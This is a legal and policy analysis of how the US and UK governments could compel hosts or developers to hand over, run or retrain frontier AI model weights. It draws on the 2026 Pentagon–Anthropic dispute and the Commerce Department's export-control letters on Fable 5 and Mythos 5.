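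The allocation power is almost untested. James Baker, a former military appeals judge cited by Rozenshtein, found that the government has barely used it since the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the statute requires the president to find that a material is scarce and critical, and that it cannot otherwise be obtained without hardship to civilian buyers. This test applies to controls on a material's general distribution in the market. An order for one company's model would not obviously be such a control, so the argument that weights are never scarce may not protect a developer.

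#### Information and inspection

Section 705 lets the president obtain information, require reports, and inspect the records, premises or property of any person, as far as he thinks necessary to administer or enforce the Act. Officials can issue subpoenas under the section and ask a federal court to enforce them. The maximum fine for refusing to comply is $10,000, which a bill now before Congress would raise to $100,000. The government generally must not disclose confidential information it obtains, but the section does not itself bar recipients from disclosing the demand. It provides no payment for complying.

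President Biden relied on this power in 2023 when he ordered AI companies to report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of weights. President Trump has since rescinded that order. Reporting on how a company guards its weights is very different from handing them over, but the words "information" and "property" are broad, and a lawyer could argue that inspecting a model includes running it. Copying the weights would be harder to defend, since the section is for administering the Act, not for acquiring products. No court seems to have ruled on the question.

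#### Immunity and the old power to requisition

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects people from liability for damages or penalties for acts that result from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A host that hands over weights under such an order therefore has a defence against the developer, and less reason to challenge it.

Title II of the original Act allowed the president to requisition equipment and supplies needed for defence in return for just compensation, but Congress let it expire in 1953. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) counts only three of the seven original titles as still in force. The government therefore cannot use the Act to seize deposited weights and compensate the owner. It has to present any demand under the Act as a contract, an allocation or an inspection.

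The president also cannot seize property on his own authority whenever he thinks defence requires it. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman, who had taken over the steel mills to prevent a strike, because Congress had not authorised the seizure. An older seizure power survives in the law on military conscription, which lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take over a plant that refuses, with fair compensation. That law refers to plants and mines, so lawyers would have to read it very broadly to apply it to a university computing centre.

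#### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Defense Production Act was in force in late November 2026, but only until 11 December. It had been due to expire on 30 September, but a spending law extended it (Congressional Record, 1 September 2026). President Trump signed that law the next day, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. The administration used the Act in October to announce $150 million for fuel production, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports, but that money comes from the Act's subsidy powers and does not compel anyone.

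Government funding runs out on the same day. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), written on 24 November, describes congressional leaders still choosing between finishing the full-year spending bills and passing another short extension. The Act has lapsed before, for some weeks in October and November 2025 and for most of a year from October 1990.

If the Defense Production Act lapsed, Title I and section 705 would stop applying until Congress revived them. Section 707 has no expiry date and would remain in force, and contracts already made under the Act would continue.

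The pending bill would extend the Act to 2031 and restrict priority orders to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no matching bill as of August. The restriction might not protect a developer much, since presidents declare national emergencies often and some last for decades.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

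Anthropic's Defense Department contract, worth up to $200 million, forbade fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company until the 27th to agree, and warned that he might otherwise invoke the Defense Production Act. The company refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

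Rozenshtein wrote the day after the meeting that the legal question depends on whether the government wanted Claude, Anthropic's model, unchanged but without the contractual restrictions, or wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself stopped refusing.

If the government only wants new terms, it can argue that it is buying the same weights with the same abilities, and that the allocation power expressly covers conditions. Anthropic could answer that the government is asking for a new product, because the restrictions are part of the service and Anthropic sells an unrestricted Claude to nobody. The Act does not clearly let the government demand products a company does not make. Agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency have claimed this power, but Baker argues that Congress would have had to grant it plainly. Rozenshtein finds the question close, and thinks the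 broad allocation language arguably favours the government.

Retraining is harder for the government to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government can argue that the Act covers retraining, since its definition of services includes developing critical technology. The major questions doctrine weighs against that argument, because under it courts doubt that Congress gave an agency a vast power through vague words. Rozenshtein also infers from the Apple cases that judges may still balk at making a company build something at odds with its own product, even though the government would have a stronger statute than it had in those cases.

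### What this means for a host that only stores a copy

Rozenshtein was writing about a developer, which sells access to its model. A research host does not sell access, and the Act's regulations help it because, by default, a company may reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". The host's ability to resist an order therefore depends on what it already does for researchers.

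If the host already runs the model for outside researchers, an order to run it for defence analysts would be for an existing service on new terms. The host could object that the developer's licence forbids such work, but the government would rely on its power to set conditions. A host would find this demand the hardest to refuse. If the government demands the weights themselves, the host can reply that it has never supplied them to anyone and has no right to sell them. The government would then have to rely on its power to allocate materials, arguing that the weights are materials the host holds.

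The host may be in a weaker position than the developer was to resist a demand to retrain the model. Many research projects involve fine-tuning, and a host that offers it already provides something close to the service the government would want. A host that only stores the weights can truthfully say it offers no such service.

The government will usually prefer to compel the developer, which can supply a current model and engineers to support it. A host becomes the more attractive target when the developer has refused or is foreign.

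### The designation and the split rulings

Accounts of the dispute mention no Defense Production Act order against Anthropic. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The department issued designations under two procurement statutes. On 6 March, its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

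In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. On 27 August she permanently struck down both the designation and the ban on contractors doing business with the company. Harris and Cho report that she found violations of free speech, due process and administrative procedure law. She wrote that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The statute in her case defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she held that openly enforcing contract terms did not qualify.

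On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks was itself manipulation. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, did not think Congress meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

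The majority said it did not disagree with the California result, because the two statutes differ. Anthropic therefore won under one statute and lost under the other, and the department can exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for the department. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The government can use a designation to punish a developer for refusing its demands, though a designation does not compel anyone to hand over weights. It also affects hosts directly. If Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic had survived, the many American universities that do military research could not have accepted a deposit of weights from the company without risking their defence contracts. Under the ruling that stands, they can accept the deposit but must not use the model in their defence work. The majority's reasoning could also apply to other developers,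 because under it any company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the product.

### Whether weights are speech

A developer might also argue that the First Amendment protects its weights. Rozenshtein rejected a general right of this kind in a 2024 Lawfare article about laws against publishing weights. Federal appeals courts had treated source code as speech because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. Weights are billions of numbers that function only when a computer runs them, and people learn nothing by reading them. On this view, a law that restricts weights regulates a machine rather than expression.

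Critics answer that few people can read a musical score either, a comparison one of those appeals courts made when it protected code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Researchers also study weights directly and publish their findings, which is the purpose of a research deposit. Another argument concerns the model's output. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment protects that output, partly because users have a right to receive it. The law professor Peter Salib disagrees because nobody intends the particular message a model produces.

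The First Amendment argument matters less for a demand to copy weights than for a demand to retrain the model. Courts order people to produce diaries and letters, which are speech. But if a developer's training choices are editorial decisions, forcing it to remove a refusal to help with mass surveillance compels it to express a view it rejects. Rozenshtein calls this issue unsettled, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) several Supreme Court justices were cautious about extending protection for editorial decisions to algorithms.

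A developer has some protection when it speaks out publicly, even if the law does not protect its weights. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic partly because the government had retaliated against the company's public criticism, which would be unlawful whatever the status of the model. This protection is not reliable, because the Washington court rejected Anthropic's free speech claim over the designation it was reviewing.

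### Whether the owner gets paid

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data about its pesticides, and the agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret is property, and that its value lies in the owner's ability to exclude others.

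Monsanto won only in part. From 1972 to 1978, the pesticide statute promised confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so the EPA's use of data submitted in those years could be a taking. The statute made no such promise before 1972, and after 1978 it specified how the EPA would use the data, so companies that submitted data accepted those terms. A developer that deposits weights at a government laboratory should therefore want the government's written promise of confidentiality, since a takings claim may depend on it. A private host's promise does not bind the government in the same way.

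A developer may get no compensation when the government takes its weights as evidence. In *Hurtado v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that giving evidence is a public duty for which the government owes no compensation under the Fifth Amendment. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), prosecutors seized a wholesaler's medicines as evidence against one of its customers and kept them until they expired. The wholesaler had done nothing wrong, but a federal appeals court held that the government owed it nothing because the seizure was an exercise of the police power. A developer would be in much the same position if its weights lost their commercial value during two years in an evidence store.

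When the government owes compensation, it normally pays fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. That value is hard to determine for closed models because developers do not sell their weights, so there are few prices to compare, and a developer whose weights are copied still has the original. Suppose an agency copies a model and uses it to process 10 billion tokens (fragments of words). At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the developer would have charged $100,000. If the model cost $1 billion to train and the agency's copy leaks, the developer may lose most of its investment. Courts base compensation on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, so a judge would have to decide how likely a leak is and how soon a newer model would have made this one worthless anyway.

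The developer must sue for compensation, usually in the Court of Federal Claims, and the case may take years. *Monsanto* held that an owner who can claim compensation cannot get a court order to stop the taking. To make the claim, the owner must generally accept that the official had authority to act. A developer that thinks the order was unlawful must challenge it in another court, and quickly, because winning after the weights have been copied may neither bring compensation nor restore their secrecy.

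Foreign owners can also claim compensation. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that the government owed a Russian company just compensation for requisitioning its shipbuilding contracts in the United States during the First World War. A French developer with weights deposited in Boston could rely on that decision, but it is much less clear that a copy in Zurich would have the same protection.

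## Export controls that block a deposit abroad

The American powers described so far apply to weights that a host already holds. Export controls can apply earlier: the government can use them to stop a developer from sending weights abroad or from letting foreigners handle them in the United States. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed both restrictions on Anthropic by letter.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the main export rules, the Export Administration Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations apply to civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. Someone who wilfully exports without a required licence faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, far more than the maximum penalties under the Defense Production Act.

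### What counts as an export

Uploading weights from San Francisco to Zurich is an export, just as posting a hard drive would be. If the Zurich facility then copies the file to a backup server in Singapore, that is a re-export and can require an American licence, even though the file never passes through the United States. Handing a copy to another Swiss laboratory is an in-country transfer. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the order to Anthropic covered all three.

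American items remain subject to the regulations wherever they are. The bureau may struggle to fine a Swiss university, but it can add the university to its list of restricted buyers. American suppliers would then need a licence to sell it chips, a restriction few research hosts could ignore.

If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's country, even if nothing leaves the United States. This is called a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. For this rule, a person's country is the one where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency.

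If a host in Boston shows controlled weights to a doctoral student from Beijing who is on a student visa, it exports them to China. Showing the same file to her colleague from Beijing is not an export if he has a green card. A Beijing-born researcher with a Canadian passport counts as Canadian. Similar rules apply abroad, so the Zurich facility would make a deemed re-export to India if it showed the file to a visiting Indian researcher.

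### Who at a host receives the technology

A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives the technology in speech or writing. According to Harvard Law Review, the bureau explained in 2016 that a brief look is not necessarily a release and that potential access alone is not one.

An administrator who copies the weights from one disk to another has the whole technology. One who could log in but never does has only potential access, though the host would need good login records to prove it. A researcher who asks the model questions and reads its answers is in much the same position as an ordinary customer.

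Researchers who read activations or fine-tune the model are harder to classify. They see internal values that customers don't, but they never receive the weights file. The bureau does not appear to have ruled on this kind of access. A cautious host would treat it as a release if the work could let someone reconstruct part of the weights.

The deemed-export rule probably applies when foreign staff in the United States handle weights. The rule covers technology and source code but excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot readily read. A lawyer could argue that weights are also excluded because they resemble object code in that respect. The argument is weak because Commerce classed weights as technology in the one rule that ever listed them, and Harvard Law Review concludes that access to weights is probably a release. The argument also doesn't apply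 to sending the file abroad, because an export can consist of any kind of software.

### Why the research exclusion may not cover closed weights

American universities admit foreign students to most laboratories without export licences because section 734.8 of the regulations excludes fundamental research. The exclusion covers technology and software that arise from research in science, engineering or mathematics, if the researchers intend to publish and have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

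The exclusion covers what research produces, so a university's plan to publish everything its researchers find does not exempt the weights it hosts. Under a note in the same section, the exclusion does not cover controlled technology released to researchers for use in their research. The weights are that kind of input, because they exist before the project starts and the developer keeps them secret for commercial reasons.

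The exclusion still covers research results that the researchers are free to publish, such as a paper on how a model represents deception. It probably does not cover a fine-tuned version of the model, because that version consists almost entirely of the developer's weights and nobody intends to publish it.

The researchers can also lose their exclusion from export controls because of the deposit agreement's terms. The regulations let a sponsor review a draft for its proprietary information or for patentable inventions. An agreement that lets the developer block publication goes beyond that review. One that lets it withhold findings about dangerous capabilities might too, although many safety researchers would consider such a clause sensible. A host that wants either clause should ask its export lawyer first.

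The export regulations do not apply to technology and software that their owner has published without restriction, so a student of any nationality in Boston can study a model with public weights, such as a Kimi model.

### The weights control that nobody enforced

Until 2025 the bureau's control list did not mention model weights. In January of that year, a week before President Biden left office, his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added an entry for them, numbered 4E091. (The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.)

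The entry covered the weights of a closed model whose developer had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at full speed would need

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 10⁵) = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 12 days. Real training runs take several times longer because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The entry left out published weights, and also closed models less powerful than the best published ones.

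The rule would have required developers to get a licence to send covered weights almost anywhere, but it exempted recipients based in 18 countries, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Switzerland was not one of them, so a Swiss university would have needed an American licence to host a frontier model, while a German one might not have. The rule also covered some weights that foreign developers produced with American technology.

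Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to JD Supra. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review treated the rescission as complete in June 2026, but the entry stayed in the regulations for another five months. The bureau removed it in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

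Since then, the control list has had no entry for weights as such. A developer can send an unlisted item to most countries without a licence, unless the recipient is on a restricted list or the developer knows of a forbidden use, such as weapons development. A model that excels at breaking into computers may fall under older entries, which cover some technology for making intrusion tools. A developer planning a deposit abroad can ask the bureau for a written classification. That would settle whether the list covers the model, but it would not protect the developer from a letter like the one Anthropic received.

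### The letter of 12 June 2026

An is-informed letter tells one company that it now needs an export licence for named items. It takes effect immediately, without public consultation, and the bureau does not have to publish it. Just Security notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Commerce had never used one to restrict an AI model.

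Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has filters that block most cybersecurity work. The company offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners because of its hacking skills. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

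Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required a separate licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model. The requirement applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It covered deemed exports, so Anthropic needed a licence even to let its own foreign employees in California use the models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

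He cited two legal grounds. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)), lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets the bureau require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

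Lutnick did not explain the evidence. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's filters. The company had reviewed a demonstration and said it turned up only a few minor flaws, all previously known, that other public models could also find. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work. The two sides never publicly settled the disagreement.

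Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so that evening it switched off both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 became available.

A research host would be in a different position because it vets a few dozen people and knows their nationalities. It could shut out foreign nationals within an hour and keep the rest working, and officials would probably expect it to. Anthropic may be moving in the same direction, since HSF Kramer notes that the company changed its privacy policy during the dispute so that it could collect customers' citizenship.

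If Anthropic had deposited a copy of Mythos 5 in Zurich that May, the export would already have taken place, and a later licence requirement would not have undone it. But Anthropic could not have sent an update or helped a Swiss researcher use the copy. The letter named Anthropic, so the facility could have argued that it did not need a licence of its own until the bureau wrote to it. The facility's American parent would probably have told it to stop anyway.

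### The exemption and the withdrawal

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Its staff met officials almost daily, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, exempted more than 100 American organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The terms, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), covered the organisations listed in an annex, "their foreign national employees", and Anthropic's own foreign employees. They did not mention Fable 5.

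Those terms would suit a research host badly. An American university in the annex could have restored access for its own foreign staff, but not for a visiting researcher employed by a Canadian university, who is not its employee. A host outside the United States would have gained nothing.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the withdrawal expressly covered deemed exports and re-exports. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases (*Redeploying Fable 5*). It also promised to let federal agencies test its frontier models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

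The company got its models back by offering the government more access and influence. A university host would have little to offer in a similar negotiation, because it does not make the model and cannot change the model's safeguards without spoiling the research.

### Whether Commerce had the power

Most of the legal criticism concerns remote use. Customers reach Fable 5 over the internet, and the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. The opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access. This suggests that members thought the bureau lacked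 that power.

Commerce could answer that a customer can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough. The regulations do not treat access to object code as a release of the source code, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from one to the other.

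None of this helps a developer that wants to send a deposit abroad, because the file crosses a border and the host receives the whole model. An administrator at the host would not need to distil the model from its outputs. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because the whole model crosses the border, although he doubts that the controls reach remote use.

Other objections do apply to weights, some more strongly than others. Mayer Brown notes that the regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and that Lutnick did not identify that item. In the case of a deposit, the government could reply that the weights are required to run the model, or that they are software, which the regulations also control.

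The worldwide scope is harder to defend. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but Lutnick used it to require a licence worldwide, including for Canada and Australia. A developer could argue that a deposit in Zurich has nothing to do with Chinese military intelligence. The government would have a stronger reply than it had for ordinary customers, because it can cut off a remote user but cannot recover weights that spies steal from a Swiss laboratory.

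The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from four House members, two from each party, asks whether the department followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it controls an emerging technology. This objection applies as strongly to a deposit as to a chatbot. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters.

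#### The Legion lawsuit

The only court challenge appears to have come from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June (case 1:26-cv-02225), after some of its developers, Canadians working from Canada, lost access to Fable 5 overnight. According to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, Legion asked the judge to set the directive aside and said it would seek an early order blocking its enforcement.

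Legion argued, among other things, that the directive exceeded the department's statutory authority. Few other arguments were open to it, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the bureau's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to challenge a federal agency for acting unreasonably. A challenger must instead show that the agency had no power to act at all or that it violated the Constitution.

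After Lutnick withdrew the restrictions, Legion voluntarily dropped its claims, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No judge ruled on the arguments, so the government can send another letter on the same theory. If a host lost a planned deposit this way and sued, the restriction might be lifted before a court ruled, as it was in Legion's case.

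### Control by request

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. It created a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government their frontier models up to 30 days before release, so agencies can test them for cyber risks. Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners" to receive early access. The order expressly does not create a licensing requirement, according to HSF Kramer.

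After June, developers had reason to doubt how voluntary the arrangement was. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed outside it. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, a senior Defense Department official on the president's "super intelligence" task force, later vowed to use export controls, among other powers, against companies that do not cooperate.

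The terms of the arrangement were still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether a developer that joins may share its models with foreign governments. A developer planning a deposit abroad needs to know this, because some of the most likely foreign hosts are government institutes.

Britain's experience suggests that Washington can change its answer within weeks. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the September request to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Mint, and a senior official said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations.

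On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change the next day. Asked how durable it was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reports.

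Both the request and its reversal concerned pre-release tests, not a deposit of weights. A deposit would give a foreign government's institute much more than a test does, so the US government would have more reason to object. If it only makes a request, the host and the developer have no order to challenge in court.

### Licences for the host's chips

Even if nothing blocks the export of the weights, a foreign host needs American chips to run them. The rule that removed entry 4E091 in November 2026 also tightened the controls on advanced chips. Anyone who sends these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or transfers them within those countries, now needs a licence.

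The rule does not apply to buyers and end users that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is, though the exporter must report the sale. A host in Singapore that belongs to an American university might therefore get its chips without a licence, while the National University of Singapore would need one. Unfortunately, an American parent also gives American prosecutors their easiest way to reach a foreign host.

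Exports to the United Arab Emirates have their own licence requirement, which exempts only transactions between entities the bureau has approved in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A new research host in Abu Dhabi would need that approval or a licence. Switzerland is on neither list.

A further control applies in every country. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau sets the limit at 12 million points of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores

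989 × 16 = 15,824 points,

and the limit equals about 760 such chips. A host that runs a few copies of a trillion-parameter model for researchers, at 25 chips or somewhat more for each, stays well below that.

A host that rents its machines may still be affected, because the limit applies to the supplier's whole data centre and to other centres networked with it. A supplier that already exceeds the limit has 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or face export restrictions. Those restrictions could make it hard for the supplier to get new chips for any of its customers, including a laboratory with no Chinese users. Before signing a lease, a host can ask its supplier how much computing it sells to such companies.

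The bureau is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and may change it. The licence requirements cover exports and transfers of chips, so a host in Singapore can presumably keep using the machines it already has. It would need a licence to expand.

### Whether the weights can come back

The host state's rules might prevent a developer from bringing its copy home. American export rules do not prevent an American developer from doing so, because bringing an item into the United States is not an export.

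The United States is the clearest example. Its export regulations apply to everything on American territory, including things that foreigners made and own. If a French developer deposits weights in Boston, sending them back to Paris is an export from the United States. This normally requires no licence while weights remain unlisted. But a company not incorporated in the United States counts as a foreign person, so if the Boston host received a letter worded like Anthropic's, it could not lawfully return the weights to their owner.

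European rules also treat sending technology out of the European Union electronically as an export. Neither the EU's list of controlled items nor the Swiss list has an entry for model weights as such, since both largely follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries. Article 9 of the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use items lets a member state add its own controls for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did in 2023 for machines that make advanced chips. The Netherlands could in principle do the same for weights, though a European government would have little reason to stop an American company from taking its own model back to the United States.

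China used such rules in a commercial dispute in August 2020. While the Trump administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, Beijing added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance then needed Chinese approval to sell the algorithm that made the app valuable.

If export controls stop a host from returning a developer's weights, the developer can still ask the host to delete its copy, since export rules do not normally forbid deletion. Deletion does not help researchers, because their fine-tuned versions and recorded activations may exist only at the host. They would be wise to send home whatever the agreement and the export rules allow while a project is running, rather than leaving it all until the end.

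## Compulsory powers in Britain, the European Union, Switzerland and other host countries

Model weights exported in compliance with American rules become subject to the law of the host country. A developer can compare candidate countries by what officials can order, who issues the order, how secret it is, who reviews it and whether compensation is paid. Every country below has some legal way to make a host hand over a file. They differ in how soon an independent judge examines the order, how long the host must stay silent, and what the owner can recover afterwards.

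### British warrants for "any other information"

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* is Britain's main surveillance statute. Part 5 covers equipment interference, which means getting data out of computers by hacking or with the help of whoever runs them. A warrant can authorise officials to obtain communications, technical data about equipment or "any other information", a phrase that remains in the revised text, *Warrants under this Part*. Weights clearly qualify as other information, so there is no need to settle whether a weights file is a communication, as there would be under American surveillance law. One warrant can cover all the equipment of a named organisation.

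A cabinet minister must personally decide whether to issue a warrant to the intelligence services. The grounds are national security, serious crime, and economic well-being where it bears on national security. A Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve the warrant before it takes effect, except in urgent cases. Police chiefs can issue their own warrants to prevent or detect serious crime, with the same approval.

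Officials can serve a copy of the warrant on anyone who might be able to help, but only telecommunications operators have a duty to help. A university or other host that lets researchers log in over its own network is probably an operator. The definition in Part 9 of the Act covers anyone who controls a system in the United Kingdom that exists to transmit communications, and communications include "data of any description". Unlike the CLOUD Act's test for storage and processing services, this definition does not require an operator to serve the public.

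An operator served with a British warrant must take every reasonably practicable step that officials specify. Courts can enforce this duty only against people in the United Kingdom, so a warrant served on a facility in Zurich would have little force. Anything a London host does in accordance with a warrant is "lawful for all purposes", which probably defeats a breach of contract claim by the developer.

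A host that reveals the warrant commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. It may still consult its lawyers and make disclosures for the purposes of legal proceedings. On an aggressive reading, the exception for legal proceedings might let the host tell the developer so that the developer can sue, but few administrators would want to test that reading.

The Act limits copying of what officials obtain to the necessary minimum and requires them to destroy it once they have no more grounds for keeping it. If they pass the material to a foreign government, that government must follow similar rules only as far as the official who issued the warrant thinks appropriate. A French developer with weights in London therefore has to consider that Britain might share them with its intelligence partners.

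The developer can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases, without proving that it was targeted, but it will not do so unless it suspects that it was. The tribunal can quash a warrant, order the destruction of copies and award compensation.

Police investigating an ordinary crime can use a less secretive procedure. A 1984 statute gives special protection to material that a business holds in confidence, which would include weights held under a deposit agreement. Police normally need a circuit judge's order to obtain such material, and the host can oppose the application at a hearing. Once notified of the application, the host may not destroy or alter the material without permission. A 2000 statute lets officials with a judge's permission demand that someone decrypt data or, in some cases, hand over the key.

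### British notices that change what a host can do

A technical capability notice requires an operator to maintain the means of complying with future warrants. It can require the operator to remove encryption applied by the operator or on its behalf. Officials still need a warrant to obtain any data. An operator served with a warrant can normally refuse steps that are not reasonably practicable. But if it has ignored a notice, the Act treats as practicable any step that would have been practicable had it complied with the notice.

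A national security notice is less well known but perhaps more important for a host. It can require an operator in the United Kingdom to provide "services or facilities" that help an intelligence service work more securely or effectively. On a plain reading, that includes running a deposited model for the service's analysts. A notice cannot be used mainly for something that requires a warrant, so officials should not be able to use one simply to copy the weights.

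Both kinds of notice need a minister's decision and a Judicial Commissioner's approval, and both lapse after two years unless the minister renews them. The recipient cannot disclose them without permission. The government must contribute to the host's compliance costs, but this contribution does not cover the value of the developer's model.

The minister must consult the recipient before giving a notice. The Act's ban on disclosure applies once a notice has been given, so it may not cover a host that is still being consulted. Officials would probably ask for confidentiality before explaining anything.

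A recipient can refer a notice back to the minister, who must consult a technical board and a Judicial Commissioner. The recipient need not comply during the review, but it must not make changes that would reduce its ability to assist with warrants. A host might therefore be unable to re-encrypt the deposited weights or move them elsewhere during that time.

### The Apple notice

The only detailed public account of a technical capability notice concerns Apple. The company's Advanced Data Protection setting keeps the encryption keys for iCloud accounts on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read the accounts. Apple withdrew the setting in Britain in February 2025 after receiving a notice, according to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*.

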